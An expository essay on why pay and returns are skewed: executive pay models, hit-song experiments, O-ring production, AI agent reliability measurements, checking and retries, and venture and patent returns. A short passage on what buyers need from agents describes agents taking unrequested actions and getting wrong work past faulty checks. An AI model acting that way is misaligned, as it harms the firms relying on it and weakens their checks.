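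Each company chooses a manager at the point where a little more talent would cost as much as it adds, so W′(T) = C·S. The slope of the pay curve at any level of talent is therefore proportional to the size of the company hiring at that level. Better managers work at larger companies, so the slope rises with talent and pay is convex, even though no company in the model has a convex payoff.

Nobody can observe T directly, so Gabaix and Landier inferred it from pay and company size. For 2004, they used the value of the 250th-largest company in the United States, $25 billion, and the median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives, $8.34 million. They estimated that replacing the 250th-best manager with the best one for a year, at no extra salary, would raise the company's value by only 0.016%. Yet the best manager earns 6.3 times as much as the 250th. The table applies their estimates to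 companies of three sizes.

| Value of company | Gain from having the best manager instead of the 250th | Chief executive's pay in the model |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $4 million | $8 million |
| $200 billion | $33 million | $17 million |
| $1 trillion | $163 million | $29 million |

The improvement in management is the same in every row, but the gain is 40 times larger in the last row than in the first because the company is 40 times larger.

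Gabaix and Landier offer a check that relies much less on the model. If a $25 billion company declines to hire a better manager who costs $25 million more, its board must think that she would add less than 0.1% to its value. This shows what boards believe about talent, which may differ from the truth. They accept that true differences in talent are surely larger than the ones boards can detect from a manager's record. They also cite research in which companies did worse under a founder's child than under a manager who had won the job in competition, so a bad choice can cost a company much more than 0.016% of its value.

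Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, used a similar matching model and also found that pay varies mostly because companies differ, while CEOs differ only slightly in ability. An earlier presentation of the work (2007) still estimated that scarce managerial ability was worth $21 billion to $25 billion across the 1,000 largest companies in 2004, or over $20 million per company. It left open how much of pay levels comes from competition and how much from market failures.

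In these models, a manager's pay depends on the gaps in talent between the managers below her and on the sizes of the companies that bid for them. If every manager improved by the same amount, the companies would be worth more but pay would not change. That resembles a prize for rank, except that extra pay shrinks when the gap in talent shrinks, and the improvement is not wasted because shareholders keep the gain.

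### How well pay tracks the size of the stakes

In the model, a company eight times as large as another at the same time pays its chief executive only about twice as much. But if all large companies grow sixfold, pay at all of them should also grow sixfold, since every company has more at stake and bids more for the same people. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large American companies and the pay of their chief executives both rose about sixfold. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, added the years of the financial crisis. Company value fell by 17% and pay by 28% from 2007 to 2009, then value rose by 19% and pay by 22% from 2009 to 2011.

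Other evidence fits the model less well. Executive pay in the United States barely changed between 1936 and 1970, and Gabaix and Landier say their model would have to be modified to suit that period. They also found no sign that executive pay in Japan kept up with the 1980s boom in company values. One possible explanation is that Japanese companies promote their own staff to the top job instead of bidding for outsiders.

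Pay can also rise when neither talent nor company size does. Gabaix and Landier calculate that if 10% of companies decided to pay twice as much as others of their size, competition would double the pay of every chief executive. If 10% decided to pay half as much, all chief executives' pay would fall by only 9%. A small share of careless boards could therefore make talent look much more valuable than it is.

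### Hit songs

Artists' success can also differ more than their quality because people's choices affect one another. Rosen holds that stars are more talented than other artists, though by less than their success suggests, but *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) argues that they need not be more talented. People enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can discuss it with friends, so an artist who happens to start out slightly better known can gain followers faster than an equally talented rival.

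It is hard to separate these explanations in the ordinary music market because each song has only one history. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that gave the same songs several histories. On a website, 14,341 people, mostly from a site popular with teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A random 20% of visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and were split at random into eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. The songs appeared in random order the first time. The second time, the eight worlds listed the most downloaded songs at the top.

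Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the visitors who saw no download counts. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among those visitors, and the inequality was greater in the second experiment. A song's share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. They wrote that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

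The curve from quality to success was more convex in the second experiment than in the first, although the songs were the same. The two experiments aren't perfectly comparable, because 36% of participants were female in the first and 74% in the second. Comparisons within each experiment don't have this problem. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics.

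Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, then inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so that participants saw high download counts for the unpopular songs and low counts for the popular ones. For most songs, the false popularity became real as the 12,207 participants responded to it, though the very best songs recovered in the long run.

A record company in such a market can't count on a slightly better song earning more. It may do better to release many decent songs and promote whichever one catches on, much as an investor can hold many options and exercise only those worth exercising. A tool that writes songs cheaply would help with that, but an agent that spent months perfecting one song probably wouldn't.

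### How unequal individual output is

Steep pay would need less explaining if some people produced many times more than their colleagues. In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), O'Boyle and Aguinis compared the output of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, in 198 groups, with the bell curve that personnel research usually assumes. They argued that individual performance instead follows a power law, in which a small minority produces a disproportionate share of the output. WGBH's *Put Away the Bell Curve* (2014) reports that this pattern appeared in 186 of the 198 groups.

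Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme skew may come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. They list seven criteria that a measure should meet before anyone uses it to infer how performance is distributed. A count of Grammy nominations, for example, leaves out every musician who has never had one. Leaving out lower performers can skew a sample even when ability is normally distributed in the whole population. If a study includes only people more than two standard deviations above the mean, about 73% of them will be within half a standard deviation of the cut-off, and 6% will be more than one standard deviation above it.

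The disagreement is partly about what performance means. Beck and colleagues focus on what workers do, while O'Boyle and Aguinis count results. Employers ultimately pay for results, so a lopsided distribution of results matters even if ability follows a bell curve. But these results often include prizes for rank, such as a politician's seat or a swimmer's title. Published papers and hit records also depend on resources, reputation and luck. O'Boyle and Aguinis's data are good evidence that top performers achieve far more, but weaker evidence that each improvement in the work is worth more than the last.

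### Offers to AI researchers

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from rival AI laboratories with offers closer to the pay of sports stars than of scientists. The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down roughly half that. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had an interest in making a competitor look desperate.

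Gabaix and Landier suggest extending their model to other stars, such as lawyers, surgeons and programmers, by replacing company size with the value of what their work affects. For an AI researcher, much of that value is the laboratory's spending on computing. An offer of $250 million over four years is $62.5 million a year. At a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on computing, the researcher would earn that back by making the spending about 0.6% more productive. A researcher only slightly better than the next candidate could therefore be worth the money, even if the payoff to the work isn't convex.

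Several well-funded laboratories also started bidding for the same small group of people at about the same time. Gabaix and Landier model a similar case in which a new fund management industry competes with companies for executives. If the new industry is as large as the existing corporate sector, pay for the same talent doubles. A researcher who changes laboratories also knows what his former employer tried and what failed, so part of the offer may be payment for a rival's secrets.

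The doubling of Deitke's offer shows why pay is an unreliable measure of value. His research can hardly have become twice as good between the two offers. Either Meta's first offer was far below what it thought he was worth, or Meta was very uncertain what he was worth. The offers show that laboratories expect a great deal from better research, but they don't show whether a researcher twice as good would be worth more than twice as much.

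### When anyone can copy the best performer

The best manager commands such high pay partly because she can work for only one company. Autor (2026) stresses in the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities* that an employer also can't combine many workers into one "super-worker", so the market has to assign individuals to jobs. With software, a buyer might still be unable to combine many weak agents into a strong one, but the strong one would no longer be scarce. If the best manager were a program, the largest and the 1,000th-largest company could both run it. The talent gaps that support executive pay in Gabaix and Landier's model would close, and human managers who were no better than the program would lose their premium.

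The money could then go to whoever owns the program. Suppose 100 companies each have $1 billion at stake in the same kind of work, and the best performer gets 1% more out of it than the next best. A person with that lead can work for one company and earn up to $10 million more than her rival. A developer whose agent has the same lead can sell it to all 100 companies and collect up to $1 billion, while the developer of the next best agent has to cut its price to the cost of running the agent and makes no profit.

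The developer's payoff is therefore like a call option whose strike is the rival's quality. Once the developer is ahead, each further 1% improvement brings it another $1 billion, so it has a strong incentive to get ahead. But its customers' payoffs are still linear, since each 1% improvement is worth $10 million to each of them, however good the agent already is. The developer's steep rewards for building the best agent don't give those customers a reason to want one that never stops working.

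How long the owner keeps this income depends on how long the lead lasts. If the rival catches up, competition pushes both prices down to running costs, and customers keep the gain until competition among themselves makes them pass it on. The owner keeps more if customers find it hard to switch, and Adler's argument about artists suggests they might, because people may prefer a tool their colleagues already know. Running costs matter more for AI models than for recordings, because each use of a model takes computing power. If chips are scarce, chip owners can collect part of what the developer would otherwise have earned. The skew in earnings could then move from a few people to a few firms, which is one reason economists study "superstar firms" and their effect on labour's share of income.

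Buyers can also judge software agents more accurately than people when the work can be repeated under the same conditions, as in fixing bugs or answering customers. A board sees a manager's career only once, shaped partly by luck, but it can run an agent on the same task a thousand times. Suppose two agents succeed 80% and 81% of the time. Luck can easily hide the difference over 100 tasks, but almost never over 100,000. Buyers could then pay for differences too small to detect between people, and a small lead could win a market faster. They can't compare agents this way on work such as corporate strategy, because a company can't rerun ten years of decisions.

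## Does reliability in long chains of steps keep paying?

An agent with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. Cutting that chance to 0.1% raises the figure to 90.5%, although the two agents are hard to tell apart on a single step. The payoff to quality is itself convex here, unlike in the market for chief executives.

### Kremer's O-ring model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, turned this into a theory of production. He named it after the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In O-ring production the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin the whole. A worker's quality q is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, after that worker has done a task. Leaving out capital, a product with n tasks has an expected output of

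n·B·q₁·q₂·…·qₙ,

where B is output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. A small gain in q₁ is worth n·B times the product of all the other qualities, so it is worth more when the others are good. If quality halves in just two tasks, output falls by 75%, and so does the value of improving any of the other tasks.

As a result, strong workers end up together. Suppose two workers have a quality of 0.9, two have a quality of 0.5, and each product needs two tasks. Pairing workers of equal quality gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 good products, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. A firm that already has one strong worker can therefore outbid other firms for the second. Kremer suggests that this is one reason secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks.

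Wages are then convex in skill. A worker whose colleagues are equally skilled earns B·qⁿ, so with ten tasks, a worker of quality 0.99 earns 2.6 times as much as one of quality 0.90. Adding capital to the model makes wages rise even more steeply with skill, because firms profit from giving better equipment to workers who seldom waste it.

If only one step becomes more reliable, though, output rises linearly; it rises convexly when several steps improve together. A person usually does only a few of the steps in a long process, but a firm can use one AI model for all of them, so a better model improves every step at once. Buyers of AI agents therefore have more reason than most employers to care about small gains in reliability.

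### A hundred steps

| Quality of each step | Chance that all 100 steps succeed | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | – |
| 99% | 36.6% | 36.6 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 53.9 |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 8.5 |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

The chance of success is q¹⁰⁰, which curves upward until it reaches its maximum at q = 1, where every step succeeds. A buyer whose agent already succeeds at 99.99% of steps can raise the chance of completing the whole chain by at most one percentage point, even with a perfect agent. Each row of the table cuts the error rate tenfold, and the gains from one row to the next rise at first and then shrink to almost nothing. The search through projects with power-law results had no such ceiling, since a better project could always turn up.

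Errors don't compound just because a task is long. An agent that translates 1,000 separate letters with 99% reliability gets about ten wrong, and those errors don't affect the other 990.

The ceiling can also rise if the buyer can switch to a longer job. In Kremer's model, firms choose how many tasks their product has, and those with better workers choose more complicated products. Suppose a flawless product with n tasks is worth √n per task. A firm whose workers are right 99% of the time then does best with about 50 tasks, worth 4.3 each. At 99.9% it does best with about 500 tasks, worth 13.6 each. Every further tenfold cut in errors would triple the value per task again, as long as longer products kept becoming more valuable. So the gains from reliability run out on any fixed job, such as closing a company's accounts, but they may continue for a firm that can always find a longer and more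 valuable job.

### Checks and retries

Kremer assumes that a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones, but checking makes that possible. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a perfect check allows one retry, both attempts fail only once in 10,000 times, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 99.0% of the time. The retries add about one step per job, though the firm also has to pay for 100 checks. If it instead checked only the finished job and started again after each failure, it would need 2.7 attempts on average, or 273 steps, but fewer than three checks. Checking every step is cheaper if a check costs about as much as a step, but not if it costs twice as much.

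An imperfect check helps much less. If it misses one error in ten, the same single retry raises each step's reliability to only 99.89% and the chain's to 90%, and more retries would barely help. Wrong answers get through more often when the agent is weak. Suppose an agent gets a hard step right only 10% of the time and retries until the check passes. Of every 100 attempts, 10 are right and pass, and 9 are wrong but pass, so 47% of the accepted answers are wrong.

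As with the Erdős problems, retries help only if the agent might succeed on a later attempt. METR, a research organization that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, ran a GPT-5 agent repeatedly on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with perfect checks and unlimited retries, it probably could not have solved much more than two-thirds of them. If it had instead had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts per task would have solved 98% of them.

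A mistake in some tasks, such as a shuttle launch, leaves nothing to retry. Where workers can catch errors between stages, Kremer shows that the best workers should do the last stages, because a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he painted the face and hands if their work was acceptable.

### When AI takes over some of the steps

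*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses a model in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, as in Kremer's, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do. Automating one task leaves more time for the others, which changes the value of automating them. Suppose a product needs three tasks and the quality of a task done by hand equals the share of the day spent on it. The table gives the output for two levels of machine quality.

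| Tasks automated | Machine quality 0.2 | Machine quality 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| One | 0.050 | 0.225 |
| Two | 0.040 | 0.810 |
| All three | 0.008 | 0.729 |

The poor machine is worth using for one task but not for two, because the worker does the other two better with half a day each. With the good machine, automating the second task adds three times as much as automating the first. It is still better to leave the last task to the worker, who can now spend the whole day on it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income by making the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even when machines improve gradually. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a related point David Autor made in 2015, that when machines make some steps more reliable, the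 remaining human steps become more valuable.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, look at where the checks go. In their model, an AI system can do several consecutive steps while a person checks only the last one, and tries again until the result is right. If a check takes time t, the expected human time is

t/(q₁·q₂·…·qₙ).

Adding a step to an AI's chain lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds but saves a separate check, so it can make sense to give AI a step that people do better. In one example, AI succeeds at three neighbouring steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9. Giving each step to whichever of AI or a person needs less human time for it takes 35.4 units of human time in total. Giving all three to AI takes 15.6, although about three attempts in four fail.

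The gains from better AI then come unevenly. In another example, a person needs 6 units of time to do a step that is hard for AI and 8 to do one that is easy for AI. Checking the easy step, or a chain that ends with it, takes 4 units. AI of quality α succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α¹¹.

| AI quality α | Cheapest arrangement | Human time | Saved by raising α by 0.01 |
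|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Person does both | 14.0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | AI does the easy step | 12.7 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.93 | AI does both, one check | 9.6 | 1.15 |
| 0.99 | AI does both, one check | 4.5 | 0.51 |

The return to better AI shrinks while the arrangement stays the same, jumps when a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then shrinks again. Someone who measured it just before and after the jump would think the payoff was sharply convex, though a perfect system would still leave 4 units of checking. In the model, the check also always catches a failure, and a failed attempt uses up only the checker's time. Neither is true for an agent that can send money or delete files.

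Demirer and colleagues tested whether firms use AI in this pattern. They combined a list of the tasks in American occupations with ratings of how well AI can do each task, records of what people use Anthropic's models for, and practitioners' descriptions of business processes. Steps done by AI came in consecutive runs far more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps, and it did fewer of the suitable steps when they were scattered. A language model supplied the order of tasks within occupations, but the results also held with the practitioners' ordering. This is decent evidence that neighbouring steps matter, though they may resemble each other in ways the ratings miss. The study didn't test the jumps in the return to better AI.

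### How reliable agents are now

METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the agent has a given probability of completing it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, it estimated a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%. METR (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon rose from 60 minutes for that model to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

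Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task could explain the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, as in a chain where each step is equally likely to fail. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

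In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate after a new analysis of METR's data. For every model in the data, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. In the formula that replaced his, an exponent k of 1 would mean a constant rate. Estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people is 0.37.

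| Length of task, relative to the 50% horizon | Success, constant rate | Success, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| One tenth | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |

So agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model implied, and worse on the short ones that make up most chains. Ord adds that the curve METR uses fits the data about equally well but gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, the 99% horizon could be about 16 seconds or about five minutes, depending on the curve. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

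A falling failure rate may not mean that agents recover from mistakes. In his earlier paper, Ord pointed out that the rate can also fall because some tasks are easier than others of the same length. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the remaining runs are mostly on easier tasks, and the overall rate falls even if it is constant within each task. METR's finding that GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others suggests this is part of the explanation. A buyer who wants to lengthen a chain of steps benefits if agents recover from mistakes, but not if the rate falls only because tasks vary in difficulty.

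In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from a test of general assistance and a simulated customer service desk. The models' overall reliability score improved only slightly in 24 months, and hardly at all on general assistance. Agents that could do a task often failed on another try, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording the instructions also made many models do worse. The newest models broke the customer service rules much less often than older ones, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

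This doesn't contradict METR, because the score leaves out how often the agent succeeds. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have a 35% chance of finishing a random chain of ten tasks. But a firm can learn which tasks the second agent fails and give those to someone else, so that the agent never fails on the tasks it keeps. Rabanser and colleagues likewise write that a less capable system can be highly reliable "within its envelope". The firm can't avoid the first agent's failures this way, though that agent gains more from retries.

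They are less encouraging about whether an agent can tell its own failures from its successes, which would show a firm where to put its checks. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than before. But on general assistance, they are no better than earlier ones at picking out which of their answers are wrong, and some of the newest are worse. The study covers only two tests, with one set-up each, so its findings may not carry over to other work.

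### What the buyer needs from an agent

A firm with a 100-step job wants an agent that does each step as instructed, notices errors, retries a set number of times and stops when the last check passes. In the example, a limited agent of this kind succeeds 99.0% of the time, so a maximizing agent could add at most one percentage point. It could easily lower the success rate by more than that, because each unrequested action adds another chance of failure. If an agent took ten such actions, each with a 1% chance of ruining the job, its success rate would fall to 89.5%. Software security is similar, since an attacker may need only one flaw.

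Very costly failures justify more checks, but the gains from reliability still have a ceiling. If a failed job costs 100 times what a successful one earns, a 99% success rate means failures cost about as much as successes earn. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.01% removes nearly all of that loss. The next tenfold cut is worth only about 1% of what a successful job earns.

Firms have a stronger incentive to use more open-ended agents when they can't list or check the steps in advance, as with a long research programme. The job can still have a budget and an end date, but the firm may have to judge it by the final result. The longer an agent keeps trying, the more likely it is to get wrong work past a faulty check, so the firm would benefit from spending more on the check, and removing the agent's stopping point would make the problem worse.

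## How skewed are returns to inventions, start-ups and research?

A small share of inventions earns most of the money. Unlike a job with a fixed number of steps, which is worth the most when done without a mistake, an invention has no fixed limit on its value. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight datasets on inventions by companies and universities. The top tenth of inventions earned 48% of all returns in the least skewed dataset and 93% in the most skewed. If returns followed a pure power law, those shares would correspond to tail exponents of about 1.5 and 1.03.

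### What patents are worth

Few companies report what each invention earns, so Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, estimated the value of patents from share prices. For 1.8 million patents granted to listed American companies between 1926 and 2010, they measured how the company's shares moved relative to the market over the three days beginning with the grant. They estimated that patents cause only about 1.5% of the variation in returns on those days, so they calculated how much of each movement the patent had probably caused and multiplied that by the company's market value.

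| | Estimated effect on share price | Estimated value (millions of 1982 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Median patent | 0.27% | 3.2 |
| Average patent | 0.32% | 10.4 |
| 90th percentile | 0.53% | 22.1 |
| 99th percentile | 1.07% | 121.4 |

At the 99th percentile, a patent's value in dollars is 38 times the median, but the effect on the share price is only four times the median. Much of the skew in dollars therefore comes from differences in company size, as with chief executives' pay. The method probably understates the differences between patents, though, because it treats most of any unusual price movement as noise.

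A valuable patent also isn't always an important invention. Kogan and colleagues point out that a minor advance can earn a lot by keeping competitors out. Conversely, a patent can be cited often and still be worth little to its owner. IBM's 2001 patent on a system for reserving airplane toilets received enough citations from later patents to rank in the top fifth of patents from its year, but IBM stopped paying the fee to keep it.

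Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, found a similar gap, with tail exponents of about 3 to 5 for patent citations but only 0.6 to 1 for financial returns, measured by owners' valuations and Harvard's licence revenues. Returns also seem to be more concentrated among a few firms when innovations are more novel, as Marsili and Salter (2005) found in Dutch business surveys.

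### Why the average is hard to know

When the tail exponent is below 2, the variance is infinite and the average of past results converges very slowly. Halving the typical error in that average takes four times as many results when the tail is thin, but about 20 times as many when the exponent is 1.3. Scherer and Harhoff found that even a portfolio of many projects carries substantial risk, and concluded that people should judge a technology programme by its few big successes, even if most of its projects fail.

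When the exponent is below 1, the average doesn't settle as the sample grows. With an exponent of 0.6, a sample ten times larger typically has an average almost five times higher, because it is likely to include a much bigger success. No invention can be worth more than the world economy, so the true average is finite, but past results give little idea of what it is.

These exponents are uncertain too. A lognormal distribution, which always has a finite average and variance, fits some data on returns about as well as a power law. The economist John Cochrane found that it described venture capital returns well. Observed returns come disproportionately from successful companies, and correcting for this selection bias cut his estimate of the average return from 698% to 59%.

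### A few start-ups earn most of the money

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, most of which fail. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, studied every American start-up in a commercial database that first received early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. Investors lost money on about 55% of them. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but these produced about half of the total return. Kerr and colleagues estimated the many missing exit values, and a wide range of assumptions gave similar results.

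More recent data look at least as skewed. According to PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025), around 80% of venture investments return no more than the original stake, and fewer than 5% return at least 20 times the stake. PitchBook (2026) expected SpaceX's stock-market listing and a few other exits to generate more value than all American venture-backed exits since 2000.

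Professional investors have trouble predicting which companies will succeed. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one large, successful firm gave start-ups when they first invested. The correlation between score and return was 0.1, so the scores explained about 1% of the variation in returns. This suggests that ranking these start-ups more carefully would have added little. The firm's judgement may still have been useful for rejecting weaker start-ups, which were not included in the comparison.

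Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, tested buying a little of everything, using data on 1,808 early-stage investments on AngelList, a platform for investing in start-ups. Among the investments that made money, returns followed a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.3. Othman then simulated investors who each picked ten investments at random. After fees, an equal stake in every company did better than 74% of these investors, because most of them missed the biggest winners. AngelList has a commercial interest in this result, and many of the returns were estimates for companies that had not yet been sold.

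Even if a fund's biggest winners contribute most to its return, extra effort may be better spent elsewhere. CFA Institute (2026) argues that expected returns after tax depend most on avoiding losses, then on paying a sensible price, and least on proportionally better access to the biggest winners. Kerr and colleagues' figures show how this can be true. Suppose all the investments are the same size and the losing 55% return nothing. Turning a tenth of the losers into ordinary survivors would then raise the total return by about 7%. Turning enough survivors into big winners to increase the number of big winners by a tenth would raise it by about 4%. Each new big winner adds far more than each loser avoided, but there are nine times as many losers as big winners.

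### Capped losses and staged funding

An investor in a start-up can't lose more than the stake, but can gain hundreds of times as much. In 1999, for example, the venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google, and by 2005 its stake was worth over $4 billion. The payoff is convex in the final value of the company, like the payoff on a call option, so the investor can profit from greater variance. But each improvement in the founders' work isn't necessarily worth more than the last. Two companies with equally good products can end up with very different values because one market turned out to be large.

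Investors gain more from variance if they don't have to put in all the money at once. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs $110 to bring to market. It has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worthless, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose a test passes one project in ten and never fails a good one. A project that passes has a 10% chance of success and an expected profit of $890. The chance to test a project before paying to bring it to market is therefore worth 10% of $890, or $89. The table extends the example to tests of different quality.

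| Share of projects that pass | Chance of success after passing | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no information) | 1% | $0 |
| 50% | 2% | $45 |
| 10% | 10% | $89 |
| 1% (perfect test) | 100% | $98.90 |

A crude test produces almost half of the possible gain, and perfecting a good test adds little. The gain requires variance, because a project certain to be worth $100 would also lose $10, and no test could make it worth doing.

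Staged funding favours projects that investors can test cheaply. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that when early experiments became cheaper, investors gave small amounts to more start-ups and abandoned more of them. Innovation shifted towards fields where early results come quickly, and away from complex technologies where a first experiment costs more and reveals less. Kerr and colleagues give the example of renewable energy production, where a company may have to build a whole plant to find out whether its process works. After some expensive failures, venture investors largely stopped funding such companies.

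### Many small trials

A firm with a limited testing budget can test many ideas roughly or a few precisely. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, a draft of their paper on fat tails, worked out when each is better. In their model, a website shows each new idea to a sample of users, estimates its effect, and adopts it if the expected effect is positive.

The result depends on the tail exponent ζ of the ideas' true effects. An estimate from n users has a typical error proportional to 1/√n, so a small test can detect only effects above a threshold that is also proportional to 1/√n. With a power law, ideas above the threshold contribute an average value proportional to n^((ζ−1)/2) per test. If the firm divides N users into N/n tests, the total value is proportional to

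N·n^((ζ−3)/2).

When ζ is below 3, the exponent on n is negative and smaller tests find more value in total. With ζ = 1.15, running ten times as many tests at a tenth of the size would find about eight times as much value. When ζ is above 3, larger tests find more. With ζ = 4, the same change would lose about two-thirds of the value, because each test would be too noisy to change the firm's view of an ordinary idea. The firm should then pick a few ideas and test them on many users. The formula assumes that the firm has enough ideas to test, and it applies only to small tests, because the value of extra users always declines in very large ones.

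Azevedo and colleagues applied the model to about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which averaged about 20 million users each. They estimated a tail exponent of 1.15 for the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. They calculated that running 20% more experiments, each with fewer users, would increase the gains by about 18%. But the estimated exponents for two measures of long-run use were close to 4, which favours large tests. Bing's engineers considered these long-run measures more important, though very hard to change.

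Faulty experiments could make tails look heavier than they are, so Azevedo and colleagues removed many doubtful ones. They also warn against applying the Bing estimates to newer products or to fields such as anti-poverty programmes.

### Search models of economic growth

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain long-run growth. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, researchers draw new techniques from a distribution, and firms use the best technique found so far. If the distribution has a power-law tail, steady growth in the number of draws produces steady growth in productivity. If the tail is exponential, extra draws improve the best technique much less, and the growth rate of productivity falls towards zero.

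Charles Jones showed in 2023 that growth doesn't require a heavy tail if new ideas are combinations of old ones. Ten ingredients can make 1,023 mixtures, and 20 can make over a million. If the value of a mixture follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best of the 1,023 is worth about 7.5 on average, and the best of the million about 14.4. So doubling the ingredients almost doubles the value of the best mixture, and steady growth in the number of ingredients produces steady growth in productivity. This assumes researchers can find the best mixture without testing each one at full cost.

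When only the best result counts, each further draw adds less on average than the last, even with a heavy tail. With a tail exponent of 1.5, doubling the best result takes about 2.8 times as many draws. A fund that keeps all its winners doesn't face these diminishing returns, since twice as many equally good start-ups should earn twice as much. Historical evidence suggests research gets harder. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The returns to research can therefore be extremely skewed even as each extra researcher adds less, so a research budget can still have a sensible stopping point.

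### Credit for being first

Scientists compete partly for credit, which goes mainly to whoever publishes a result first. Suppose one laboratory will make a discovery in 12 months, a rival will make the same discovery in 13, and the discovery is worth $1 million a month to everyone else. The first laboratory gets most of the credit, but its work adds only $1 million in value for everyone else, because the rival would have made the discovery a month later. If the rival used an AI agent to finish in 11 months, it would get most of the credit instead, and everyone else would have the discovery one month sooner.

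If both laboratories had the agent and each finished two months sooner, the same laboratory would get the credit, but everyone else would gain $2 million. Speeding up a scientific race is therefore less wasteful than speeding up a lobbying contest. The prize also isn't all or nothing. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists whose rivals had published first, and found that the losing teams usually still published and received a substantial share of the citations.

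### Does AI raise average output or the best results?

A 2026 *Nature* study by Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But as fields adopted AI, the range of topics they studied narrowed by about 5%. Scientists who adopt new tools early may have been more productive anyway, and the study covers decades of AI methods, most of them older than today's language models.

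GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the conjectures that people had already proved informally but none of the harder Erdős conjectures. This suggests that AI increased the number of ordinary results before it improved the best ones. The delay may be short, because people and AI systems later solved some of the harder conjectures.

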